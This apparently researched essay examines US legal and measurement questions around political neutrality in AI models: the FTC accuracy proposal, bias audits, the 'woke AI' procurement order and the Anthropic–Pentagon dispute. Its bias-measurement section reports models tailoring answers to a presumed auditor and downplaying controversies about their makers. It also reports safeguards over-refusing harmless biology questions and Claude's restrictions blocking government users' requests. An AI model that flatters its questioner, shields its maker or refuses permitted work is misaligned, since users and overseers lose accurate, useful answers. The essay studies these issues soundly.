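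A company can also avoid deception by disclosing its aims. Spencer Fane (2026) explains that a line in the terms of service is not enough, and that the notice must be more prominent the further a model departs from what users expect. The proposal doesn't formally ban any viewpoint, so a company could sell an openly socialist or conservative chatbot. The proposal is therefore more moderate than a direct order to be neutral, but few companies would want to display a permanent notice that their product puts ideology ahead of accuracy. After *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a court might also find such a notice too controversial for the lenient *Zauderer* test.

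The two mandates apply to very different parts of a model's work.

| Use of a model | Colorado's SB 24-205 | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring job applicants | Covered | Covered if the developer secretly adjusts scores for an ideological aim |
| Writing interview questions for an applicant | Probably covered | Covered if the developer secretly steers the questions |
| Telling a student why few engineers are women | Not covered | Covered if the developer secretly steers the answer |
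| Refusing to discuss abortion with anyone | Not covered | Probably covered if the developer does not tell users |

The FTC's proposal therefore affects ordinary political conversation much more directly than Colorado's law did. Even Gemma's refusal to take sides on abortion might count as deceptive if Google had not clearly announced it.

Comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would be guidance on how the FTC reads an existing law and would not bind the courts.

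### Is there a neutral model to distort?

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, argue that every developer has to choose which answers to reward, so there is no unaltered model to distort. An individual factual claim can be accurate or inaccurate, but the groups think it makes no more sense to call a whole language model "accurate" than to call a search engine's ranking accurate.

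This is a good objection to the executive order's idea that states are altering otherwise truthful answers. It is weaker against the FTC's deception argument. Even if every model reflects choices, a company can still secretly instruct its model to give an answer the company believes is false.

It may be difficult to prove that a company has done this. xAI's complaint describes a test in which a blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fuel a car. Only Grok said to drive. xAI suggests that the others have "some form of eco-bias", but failing to account for the car having to be at the pump looks more like a reasoning mistake. The FTC would allow a mistake and punish a hidden bias, so its investigators would have to tell the two apart. In comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) calls the distinction sensible and wants the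 FTC to expand it. The best evidence would usually be a developer's internal instructions, since an answer alone rarely shows why the model gave it.

On some questions, an official could not safely treat any answer as the accurate one. The complaint also cites a survey by the Crime Prevention Research Center in which only Grok and one other system denied that gun bans had reduced murder rates in some countries. xAI offers this as evidence of its competitors' liberal bias, but an FTC lawyer could not accept it without first deciding how gun bans affect murder rates.

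Consumer lawyers dispute the FTC's assumption that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says the assumption contradicts more than a decade of research. The effect on accuracy depends on the correction. If old data lead a lender's model to underestimate how often women repay loans, correcting the bias makes the model more accurate. But if two groups do repay at different rates, forcing equal approval rates could make it less accurate.

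### What customers expect and what states may require

ICLE, a research centre that takes an economic approach to law, doubts that companies have promised what the FTC says they have. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI contain similar warnings. But these warnings are about mistakes, and don't tell users that a company might deliberately make its answers less accurate.

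Sayyed makes the stronger point that the theory of implied promises goes beyond the FTC's own longstanding policy on deception. Customers may well expect a chatbot to try to be accurate, but it is much less clear that they expect it to have no values. A user might be glad that a chatbot avoids insulting people, even if the company never said it would.

The FTC's argument about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law, and that only Congress can override such laws. Congress has considered a moratorium on state AI laws but has not passed one. ICLE says it knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also obeying the FTC Act.

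Sayyed points out that the disclaimer option makes the FTC's position even harder to defend. If a company can avoid deception by telling users what its model prioritises, it can follow the state's rule and tell users that it does. The two laws would conflict only if the state also forbade the disclosure.

Some supporters of uniform federal policy also raise these objections. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state laws threatens AI companies, since they cannot build a different model for every state. It wants Congress to create a national framework but opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency. ICLE, which also favours uniform federal policy, asks for substantial changes to the proposal.

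### A false claim and a general duty of truth

The FTC's best reply is that the law already punishes companies for lying about their products. If a company advertised a politically neutral assistant but secretly instructed it to praise one party's candidates, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the instruction without deciding which party deserves praise. People now use chatbots for financial, legal and medical questions, and FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of these systems has become a consumer protection issue. ICLE accepts that the FTC may act against false advertising for AI.

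The reply also answers part of the digital rights groups' comparison with the press. The groups imagine an agency that makes newspapers change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer whenever it thinks they have put ideology ahead of accuracy. Almost everyone would object to that. But a newspaper that lied to advertisers about its circulation would be committing fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect.

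*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) helps separate these cases. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, a lie that Congress had made a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the law, though no single opinion had a majority. Four justices rejected the idea that false statements as a group lack First Amendment protection, and warned against giving the government a general power to punish them. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan applied a less demanding test but agreed the law went too far. Breyer thought laws against false statements about subjects such as history and the social sciences were especially dangerous, because they could suppress true statements too.

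None of this protects fraud. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law, which punishes people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Court had already allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers for allegedly misleading donors about how much of their money would go to Vietnam veterans, but it stressed that the state must prove much more than a false statement.

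After *Alvarez*, a rule against using a specific false claim to sell a model is fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. A rule requiring a model to be truthful about everything is not, because it would let officials punish a wrong answer about history that cheated nobody. A duty to be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", the sixth test case, has the same problem unless it covers only what a company has promised.

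The FTC has not clearly limited its proposal in this way. If it can infer a promise of accuracy whenever a company sells a chatbot, its power over false advertising would let it impose something close to a general duty of truth. The proposal's examples also lean in one political direction. The digital rights groups quote its warnings about developers who try to correct "historical injustices" or who pursue "so-called 'equity'". They connect these warnings to the earlier Executive Order 14319, which lists ideas about race and gender that the administration rejects. A policy against hidden aims would be easier to defend if it also gave conservative examples, and the FTC would have to enforce it in those cases too.

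### The same power in an opponent's hands

A rule passes a symmetry test if its defenders would accept the same power in their opponents' hands. The digital rights groups apply this test to the FTC by imagining a future commission that finds "suppression of accuracy" in a model's answers about climate science, vaccine safety or American history. They say they would oppose that commission too.

Grok would be an obvious target. xAI's published instructions for Grok 4.1 allow it to ignore a user's restrictions on some political questions and give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. That might count as steering a model away from what its user asked for. xAI publishes these instructions on a website for programmers, and the FTC may not consider that prominent enough. A Democratic commission could also cite Timoneda's finding that Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservative users on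 abortion. Many supporters of the current proposal would probably call such an investigation censorship. But they would have little reason to object if the same commission punished a company for advertising a model as neutral while secretly instructing it to support Republicans. The narrow rule against false claims therefore passes the test, while the broader theory of implied promises probably fails.

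Colorado's law also gives a mixed result: its basic duty passes fairly easily, because it protected men and women, and people of every race, but the exception is harder to judge. If a conservative state copied the law but exempted recruitment meant to "increase viewpoint diversity or redress discrimination against conservatives", some defenders of Colorado's law would accept this because it only widens the pool of applicants, but others would see a political favour. They might worry even more about who interprets the exception. According to xAI, SB 24-205 did not define "historical discrimination" and left the attorney general to interpret it, so an official with different politics could have read it very differently.

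The test applies to the critics as well. xAI told the Colorado court that developers make editorial judgments at every stage of building a model, and that the state may not change those judgments. If that is right, the state also may not change the judgments of a competitor that trains its model to promote progressive ideas, at least if the competitor doesn't lie to its customers about it. EPIC defends the states' freedom to regulate AI, so it cannot reject a conservative state's law merely because it dislikes that state's politics.

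This test is useful for finding rules that seem safe only because their defenders trust the officials in charge, but it does not settle whether a rule is right. In 1964 many segregationists would have rejected a ban on racial discrimination whoever enforced it, and they would have been wrong. Legislators from both parties might accept a ban on insulting legislators, but their agreement would not make the ban right.

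The result also depends on how people describe the power. Most people would let their opponents punish lies in advertising, but few would let them decide when a chatbot has been dishonest about race. Either description could fit the FTC's proposal. The first would be accurate if the FTC had to prove that a company made a specific claim and gave its model instructions that contradicted it, and the second if the FTC could infer the claim and judge the model's answers for itself.

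## Can political neutrality be measured well enough to enforce?

A government that requires a model to be "ideologically neutral" needs a way to tell when a model isn't. Researchers have several ways to measure political bias, and these are good enough to show that bias exists. But the results depend so much on the method that an official could often decide whether a model passes by choosing the test.

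### Ratings by users

The most direct way to measure political neutrality is to ask people whether a model's answers seem slanted. In a study that Harrison (2025) describes for Stanford's business school, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the models used more ambivalent language and people perceived less slant.

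Many Democrats saw the slant too, so the result is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But people can perceive slant even in an accurate answer. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing topics that depend mostly on values. They still cautioned, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), that perceived slant is "only one among a variety of criteria" for judging a model.

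### Political questionnaires

An easier method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people, such as the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and place its answers on a left-right scale. Most models land on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) got the same result with six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, then repeated the questions with an added sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

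On 500 survey questions that divide the parties, the models had been closer to Democrats than to Republicans 70 to 77 percent of the time. The added sentence lowered that share to between 14 and 43 percent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect. When the user gave no identity, the models usually guessed that a researcher or pollster was asking, and 75 percent of the time they predicted that this person wanted the Democrats' answer. Part of the left lean on questionnaires may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to what they predict a researcher or pollster wants.

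A model's questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to how it will vote on a concrete proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire, and they generally agreed most with parties on the left. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the official summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused. Most of the others agreed most with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Grok 4.20 voted against 45 of the 48 proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like caution than ideology. Some of the shift may come from replacing the questionnaire's four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote, but a regulator would also have to choose an answer format.

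### Paired prompts

Developers tend to test how a model treats users who ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a pair about healthcare policy from Democratic and Republican perspectives. A second model judges whether the two replies are equally helpful and well argued. It also records refusals and whether the replies mention opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that included measures of bias.

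This method doesn't require anyone to locate the political centre, but somebody still has to decide which requests mirror each other, and the grader may be biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness judgments 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. The agreement between models is only limited reassurance, because Hall's team found that models are bad at predicting whether people will see an answer as biased.

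OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* takes topics from US party platforms and scores replies on five kinds of bias, such as dismissing the user's viewpoint. OpenAI based the scoring on reference answers that illustrate its Model Spec, so the test partly measures how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity. The company estimated in 2025 that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT replies had nothing to do with politics.

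Paired prompts and questionnaires can rank models in opposite orders. Llama 4 Maverick did worst on Anthropic's paired-prompt test but came closest to the centre when Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the Political Compass questionnaire. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's test but scored firmly on the left on the Political Compass. Both results can be right, since a model can lean left when someone asks for its opinion and still write a good essay for either side.

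Small changes to one test can affect its results just as much. The Washington Post asked chatbots political questions and counted how often they gave only left-leaning arguments. *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two models while removing the newspaper's conditions one by one.

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5: left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8: left-only answers |
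|---|---|---|
| As the Post reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Questions on fringe positions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's writing instructions did not mention politics, but one told the model not to give "the essay" a title, and the post's author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged one-sided arguments. The author also had to decide which positions were fringe, and kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of each party took the side the Post had assigned to it. Even then, under a stricter scoring rule, 72.6 percent of the same GPT-5.5 replies that had produced the 15.8 percent figure showed some preference for the left.

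Most of these tests also involve only one reply at a time. *PoliticsBench* tested eight models in longer role-play scenarios and found that they committed more strongly to a position as the scenario went on.

### Separating preference from accuracy

A model may favour one side because the evidence supports it. David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock try to distinguish this from bias in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a proposal on the research-funding site Manifund. They give a model one score for *viewpoint preference* (VP), which is how much it favours certain views or people, and another for *epistemic integrity* (EI), which covers accuracy, fair use of evidence and good forecasting. They define ideological bias as VP × (1 − EI).

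If a model has a viewpoint preference of 0.6, its bias is only 0.06 when its epistemic integrity is 0.9, but 0.3 when its integrity is 0.5. This scoring makes sense for a question like whether the Earth is flat, but less sense for abortion, where accuracy alone cannot show which side is right. A model with perfect integrity would by definition have no bias on abortion, however strongly it favoured one side.

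Their "turnabout tests" avoid much of this problem. A tester gives a model the same material twice and changes only a political cue, such as the politics of the person who wrote a mathematical proof. According to Rozado's 2026 summary of results from thirty models, the models favoured left-leaning people only modestly in such cases, and more capable models did so less. The left-leaning asymmetry was larger when models judged politically framed evidence, such as news articles and data on policy outcomes, and more capable models were no better. Telling models to ignore irrelevant political cues helped only partly.

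These tests are probably the most promising for a regulator, because everyone can agree that an author's party should not change the grade for a proof. But they cover only a small part of what people ask chatbots about politics.

### Detecting a change

Another kind of audit checks whether a model's answers have changed, without defining neutrality. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) ask a model the same few questions repeatedly, wait, and ask again. A program turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the averages of the two batches. It then shuffles replies between the batches many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the model has probably changed.

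Kröger and Barkett tested this by adding a religious identity or a belief in a political conspiracy theory to some models' system prompts. Across 100 trials for each combination of model and topic, the method was right 95 to 100 percent of the time, even though the conspiracy prompts included an instruction not to mention the belief. With Grok 4's long published prompt, it detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 trials without a change.

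A regulator cannot use the method to determine whether a change made the model more or less neutral. It would never flag a model that was slanted from the start, but it would flag one whose developer had corrected a slant. Even a typing error in a system prompt can trigger it. It also hasn't been shown to work on changes made through retraining. A positive result is therefore better treated as a reason to ask the developer questions than as proof of wrongdoing.

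Statistical tests can also find slants that users would miss. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some models downplay controversies about the companies that made them, although it found no evidence of this in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. This kind of bias is neither left nor right, so a political questionnaire would not detect it.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Some researchers think a perfectly neutral model cannot exist, so no test could identify one. Jillian Fisher and colleagues titled a 2025 paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, though the rest of the title says there is a way to approximate neutrality.

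Political neutrality is hard to measure partly because it needs a baseline, and baselines vary by country and change over time. A model that treats public health insurance as ordinary sounds moderate in Britain and left-wing in the United States. According to the LessWrong post, most American conservatives supported birthright citizenship until recently, so a model that still supports it can appear to have moved left without changing its answer.

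Balance can also mislead, as when an answer gives equal space to people who think the Earth is flat. *Polistemics* (2026), a benchmark for political information, therefore penalises both false certainty and false uncertainty. Asking the public may not settle where balance should end, because people who ask for truth mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that most of them just wanted facts, but some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves.

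Refusing to answer doesn't make a model neutral. Refusing to discuss abortion implies that the subject is best avoided, and people who consider it an urgent moral question will disagree.

Perfect neutrality is out of reach for these reasons, but some answers can still be much fairer than others. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer by how people on each side of an issue rate it. They first rule out any answer that could gain approval from one side without losing any from the other. Among the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

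A test of the definition involved 7,434 Americans, 20 disputed issues and 1,600 replies to prompts based on Reddit posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies with one paragraph for each side got an average approval of 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals. GPT-5.4's default replies got 0.60 from conservatives and 0.72 from liberals. Grok 4.1's got 0.60 and 0.61, so they were about as balanced as the two-sided replies but less popular with both groups. On average, people's approval of the two-sided reply was less than 10 percent below their approval of one that took their side.

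This is the best evidence that approximations can work, at least in the United States, though they work less well on some issues than others. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion when the reply included both sides, and one participant complained that school vouchers did not have "two sides". The study deliberately left out purely factual disputes, such as whether the climate is changing. A mandate that requires both truth and neutrality would need another standard for those disputes, and the two standards can conflict.

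### One answer under two standards

For example, suppose a user asks a model whether rent control makes housing more affordable in the long run. Suppose also that 80 percent of economists say no, while the public is evenly divided (these figures are invented).

One regulator wants the model to represent expert consensus, so 80 percent of the answer should support "no". Another wants it to balance public opinion, so 50 percent should. Each regulator deducts one point from 100 for every percentage point by which the answer misses its target, and requires a score of at least 90.

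| Share of the answer supporting "no" | Expert-consensus score | Public-opinion score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 (pass) | 70 (fail) |
| 65% | 85 (fail) | 85 (fail) |
| 50% | 70 (fail) | 100 (pass) |

The developer cannot satisfy both regulators, and a compromise satisfies neither. Even with a single standard, people would still disagree about whether housing lawyers count as experts, or whether "the public" means a city or a whole country. If public support for rent control rose to 70 percent, the second regulator would also have to decide whether "balance" still meant equal space.

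### Refusing weapons requests is easier to measure

Success is easier to define for biological weapons than for political neutrality, because nearly everyone wants a model to refuse the most dangerous requests. Testers can write a set of dangerous requests and a set of harmless ones, then count how many of each a model refuses. They need both counts because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the dangerous set but be useless to biologists. Dhingra (2026) notes in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that safety tests reward a model for responding the same way however people prompt it, but uniform answers about values can erase real differences between people.

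These tests have problems too. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the blog thezvi, criticizes the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for diverting a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an older model answered flagged requests in Anthropic's coding tool, but most testers used a different connection that returned a refusal. They had to decide whether to count the refusal as a failure or let the older model try.

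Scientists will also disagree about borderline requests, such as a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus spreads. But they can investigate how much an answer would help an attacker and how much of it is already in textbooks. No similar investigation can show how much space an answer about abortion should give each side.

### What this means for enforcement

American courts can strike down a law as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). Minnesota banned "political" clothing and badges at polling places and let election workers decide what counted. The state's lawyer suggested that they could turn away a voter whose shirt showed the text of the Second Amendment, but not one whose shirt showed the First. The Court accepted that a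 state may keep some political messages out of polling places, but it struck down the ban because officials had no sensible way to apply it.

A bare duty to be "ideologically neutral" has much the same defect. An official who disliked OpenAI could cite the test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time, while a friendlier official could cite the one that found 15.8 percent. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall similarly complains that the White House's demand for unbiased AI doesn't yet explain how to define or measure bias.

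A legislature could remove much of the vagueness by specifying a test, including its questions, scoring and pass mark. But developers would train their models to pass it, perhaps without changing how the models answer other questions. A precise test would also make it easier to argue that the rule is viewpoint-based. If the test includes a question about whether the 2020 US election was stolen, the legislature has to decide whether both answers deserve equal treatment, and it takes a side either way.

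Narrower rules are easier to enforce. A law could prohibit hiring models from scoring otherwise identical CVs differently because one applicant volunteered for Republicans and another for Democrats, and a turnabout test could check this without anyone defining the political centre. For ordinary political conversation, governments could publish measurements of neutrality instead of punishing companies based on them. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that policymakers and the public need monitoring to understand how AI affects politics. Monitoring can use several imperfect tests and report where their results differ, but a regulator that wants to fine a company has to decide which result to rely on.

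## May the government set political conditions on the models it buys?

A government that dislikes a model's politics can buy a different model instead of fining the developer. American courts give the government much more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. A health department can hire a copywriter to discourage smoking without also paying for advertisements in favour of it, and an army can order maps that show only the borders its government recognises. Neither purchase stops anyone else from publishing what they like.

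Vague conditions also cause fewer legal problems when the government is spending money. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" in awarding grants to artists, but said the same words might be too vague in a criminal law or a regulation. A duty to be "ideologically neutral" could therefore be valid as a contract term even if it would be too vague as a rule for everyone.

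### When the government speaks for itself

The First Amendment limits what the government may do to private speech, but the government may take sides in its own speech. Summum, a small religious group, asked a Utah city to put up a monument to the group's principles in a park that already had a Ten Commandments monument. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let the city refuse because the permanent monuments a city accepts for its parks are the city's own speech, even when private groups donate them.

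The government can't turn private speech into its own merely by approving it. Boston let private groups fly flags outside city hall and had never refused one until a man asked to fly a Christian flag. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Court ruled against the city because it had made almost no effort to control what the flags expressed.

The answers a chatbot gives on a tax agency's website are probably government speech if the agency controls the chatbot's instructions. When a clerk uses a model to summarise a file, the government isn't speaking to the public, but it can argue that it is choosing a tool. Neither argument covers the version of the model that the developer sells to everyone else.

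### Conditions on public money

In 1988 the Reagan administration barred family planning projects funded by a federal grant program from advising patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), reasoning that the government may pay for one activity without paying for the alternative. The rule applied only to the funded project, so clinics could still give abortion advice through a separate project with its own funding.

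Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and often criticised the county's commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the government may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking about public matters, unless its legitimate interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers companies bidding for a new contract, but some lower courts have since extended it to them.

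Congress offered billions of dollars to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some organisations feared that this would make it harder to work with prostitutes. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. The government may decide what its programme pays for, but it may not use the funding to control what a recipient says outside the programme. The government suggested that an organisation could express a different view through an affiliate. The Court replied that an organisation required to profess the government's belief as its own would look hypocritical if it did so.

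### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed in accordance with two principles. Together, these principles are almost identical to the sixth test case. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

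The order describes DEI as an "existential threat to reliable AI". Its description of DEI covers both the suppression of facts about race or sex and "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Its examples are similarly mixed. One is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which a customer of any politics might consider a defect. But whether systemic racism exists is politically disputed, and the order names no conservative idea that a model should avoid. The same rule, if imposed on private companies, would very probably be viewpoint-based.

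Under a large exception to the neutrality principle, developers may build ideological judgments into a model if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order tells the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations and, where practicable, not to make them reveal the model's weights. A vendor could therefore keep some of its model's values if it described them openly.

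The Office of Management and Budget issued its memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025 and gave agencies until the following March to update their purchasing procedures. The memorandum mostly requires documents from vendors, who must normally provide their acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including information about system prompts and bias tests. The memorandum doesn't set a pass mark for neutrality.

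New contracts must also require the model to comply with both principles. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time and the agency ends the contract, the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. That gives a vendor some reason to be more cautious than the order requires, especially since the official who judges the model's neutrality may also decide whether to renew the contract.

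### One model or two?

In July 2025, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to leading AI companies urging them to resist the order. He argued that using political power to change what chatbots say would be unconstitutional even if the complaints of bias were accurate, and that federal contracts would give companies a strong financial reason to avoid upsetting the administration. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told TechCrunch that the order was clearly intended as viewpoint discrimination, since the government had just signed a contract for Grok, which had recently praised Hitler.

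Lemley is probably right about the intention behind the order, but that doesn't settle whether the order is lawful. The rule in *Rust* also favoured one side of a dispute, and the Court upheld it because it applied only to what the government was paying for. Markey's point about money is more important, because a company that sells the same model to everyone may change the public's chatbot to keep one federal customer.

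The answer therefore depends on whether a vendor can supply a separate version for the government or must change its public model. If a separate version is enough, the order resembles the rule in *Rust*. If the government would reject a compliant version because the vendor's public chatbot still discusses systemic racism, the order resembles the pledge against prostitution.

Since March 2025, Anthropic has offered national security users a separate set of models, Claude Gov, with different safeguards and terms of use from its commercial models. Political tone may be even easier to vary between versions, since a developer can often change it with a system prompt. Retraining is more expensive, and a small company may not be able to afford two models. But the Court in *Rust* didn't ask whether each clinic could easily afford a separate project, so a vendor would probably need to show that the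 government demanded a change to its public model, not just that one model was cheaper.

The order's wording leaves some doubt because a requirement about how a vendor *developed* a model could apply to the training behind both versions, even if the government's version has its own system prompt. Agencies could remove most of this doubt by judging only the product they receive.

| Condition in a contract | What it controls | Closest precedent | Likely result |
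|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's public chatbot must explain the agency's policies as the agency does | The government's own message | *Summum* | Valid |
| The version sold to the agency must not promote DEI | A tool the government pays for | *Rust* | Probably valid |
| The vendor's public chatbot must follow the same rule | Private speech outside the contract | *Alliance for Open Society* | Probably invalid |
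| The vendor must declare that it opposes DEI | The vendor's own beliefs | *Alliance for Open Society* | Invalid |
| The vendor must stop criticising the president | The vendor's own speech | *Umbehr* | Invalid |

A Democratic administration would have the same freedom. In 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to check certain AI systems for algorithmic discrimination, and either reduce it or stop using the systems. Anyone who thinks a government may buy only models that avoid DEI should accept that another may buy only models that promote it. Some supporters of each policy would dislike this, but voters can replace a government whose purchases they object to, and people outside government can still buy a different model.

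### The limits Anthropic would not drop

A much larger dispute about government purchases began with two restrictions in Anthropic's terms of use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

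In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

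Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that otherwise he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

President Trump responded the next day by calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordering every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

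### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In both, it argued that the government was retaliating against its speech. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists former judges, retired officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians among Anthropic's supporters.

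The government said it had lost trust in a supplier that might interfere with military operations. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour. He also mentioned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

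Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin found that Anthropic had shown all three. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

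Lin also found little evidence of a real security threat. By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or that the Pentagon tested each new model first. The day after Hegseth finalised the label, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The law at issue in Lin's court covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description.

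The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other label while it considered the case, and on September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. The 2018 law in that case is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The majority found that this risk remained even though Anthropic couldn't change an installed model, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would train them.

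On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for supporting AI regulation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges pointed to occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about the version the military used.

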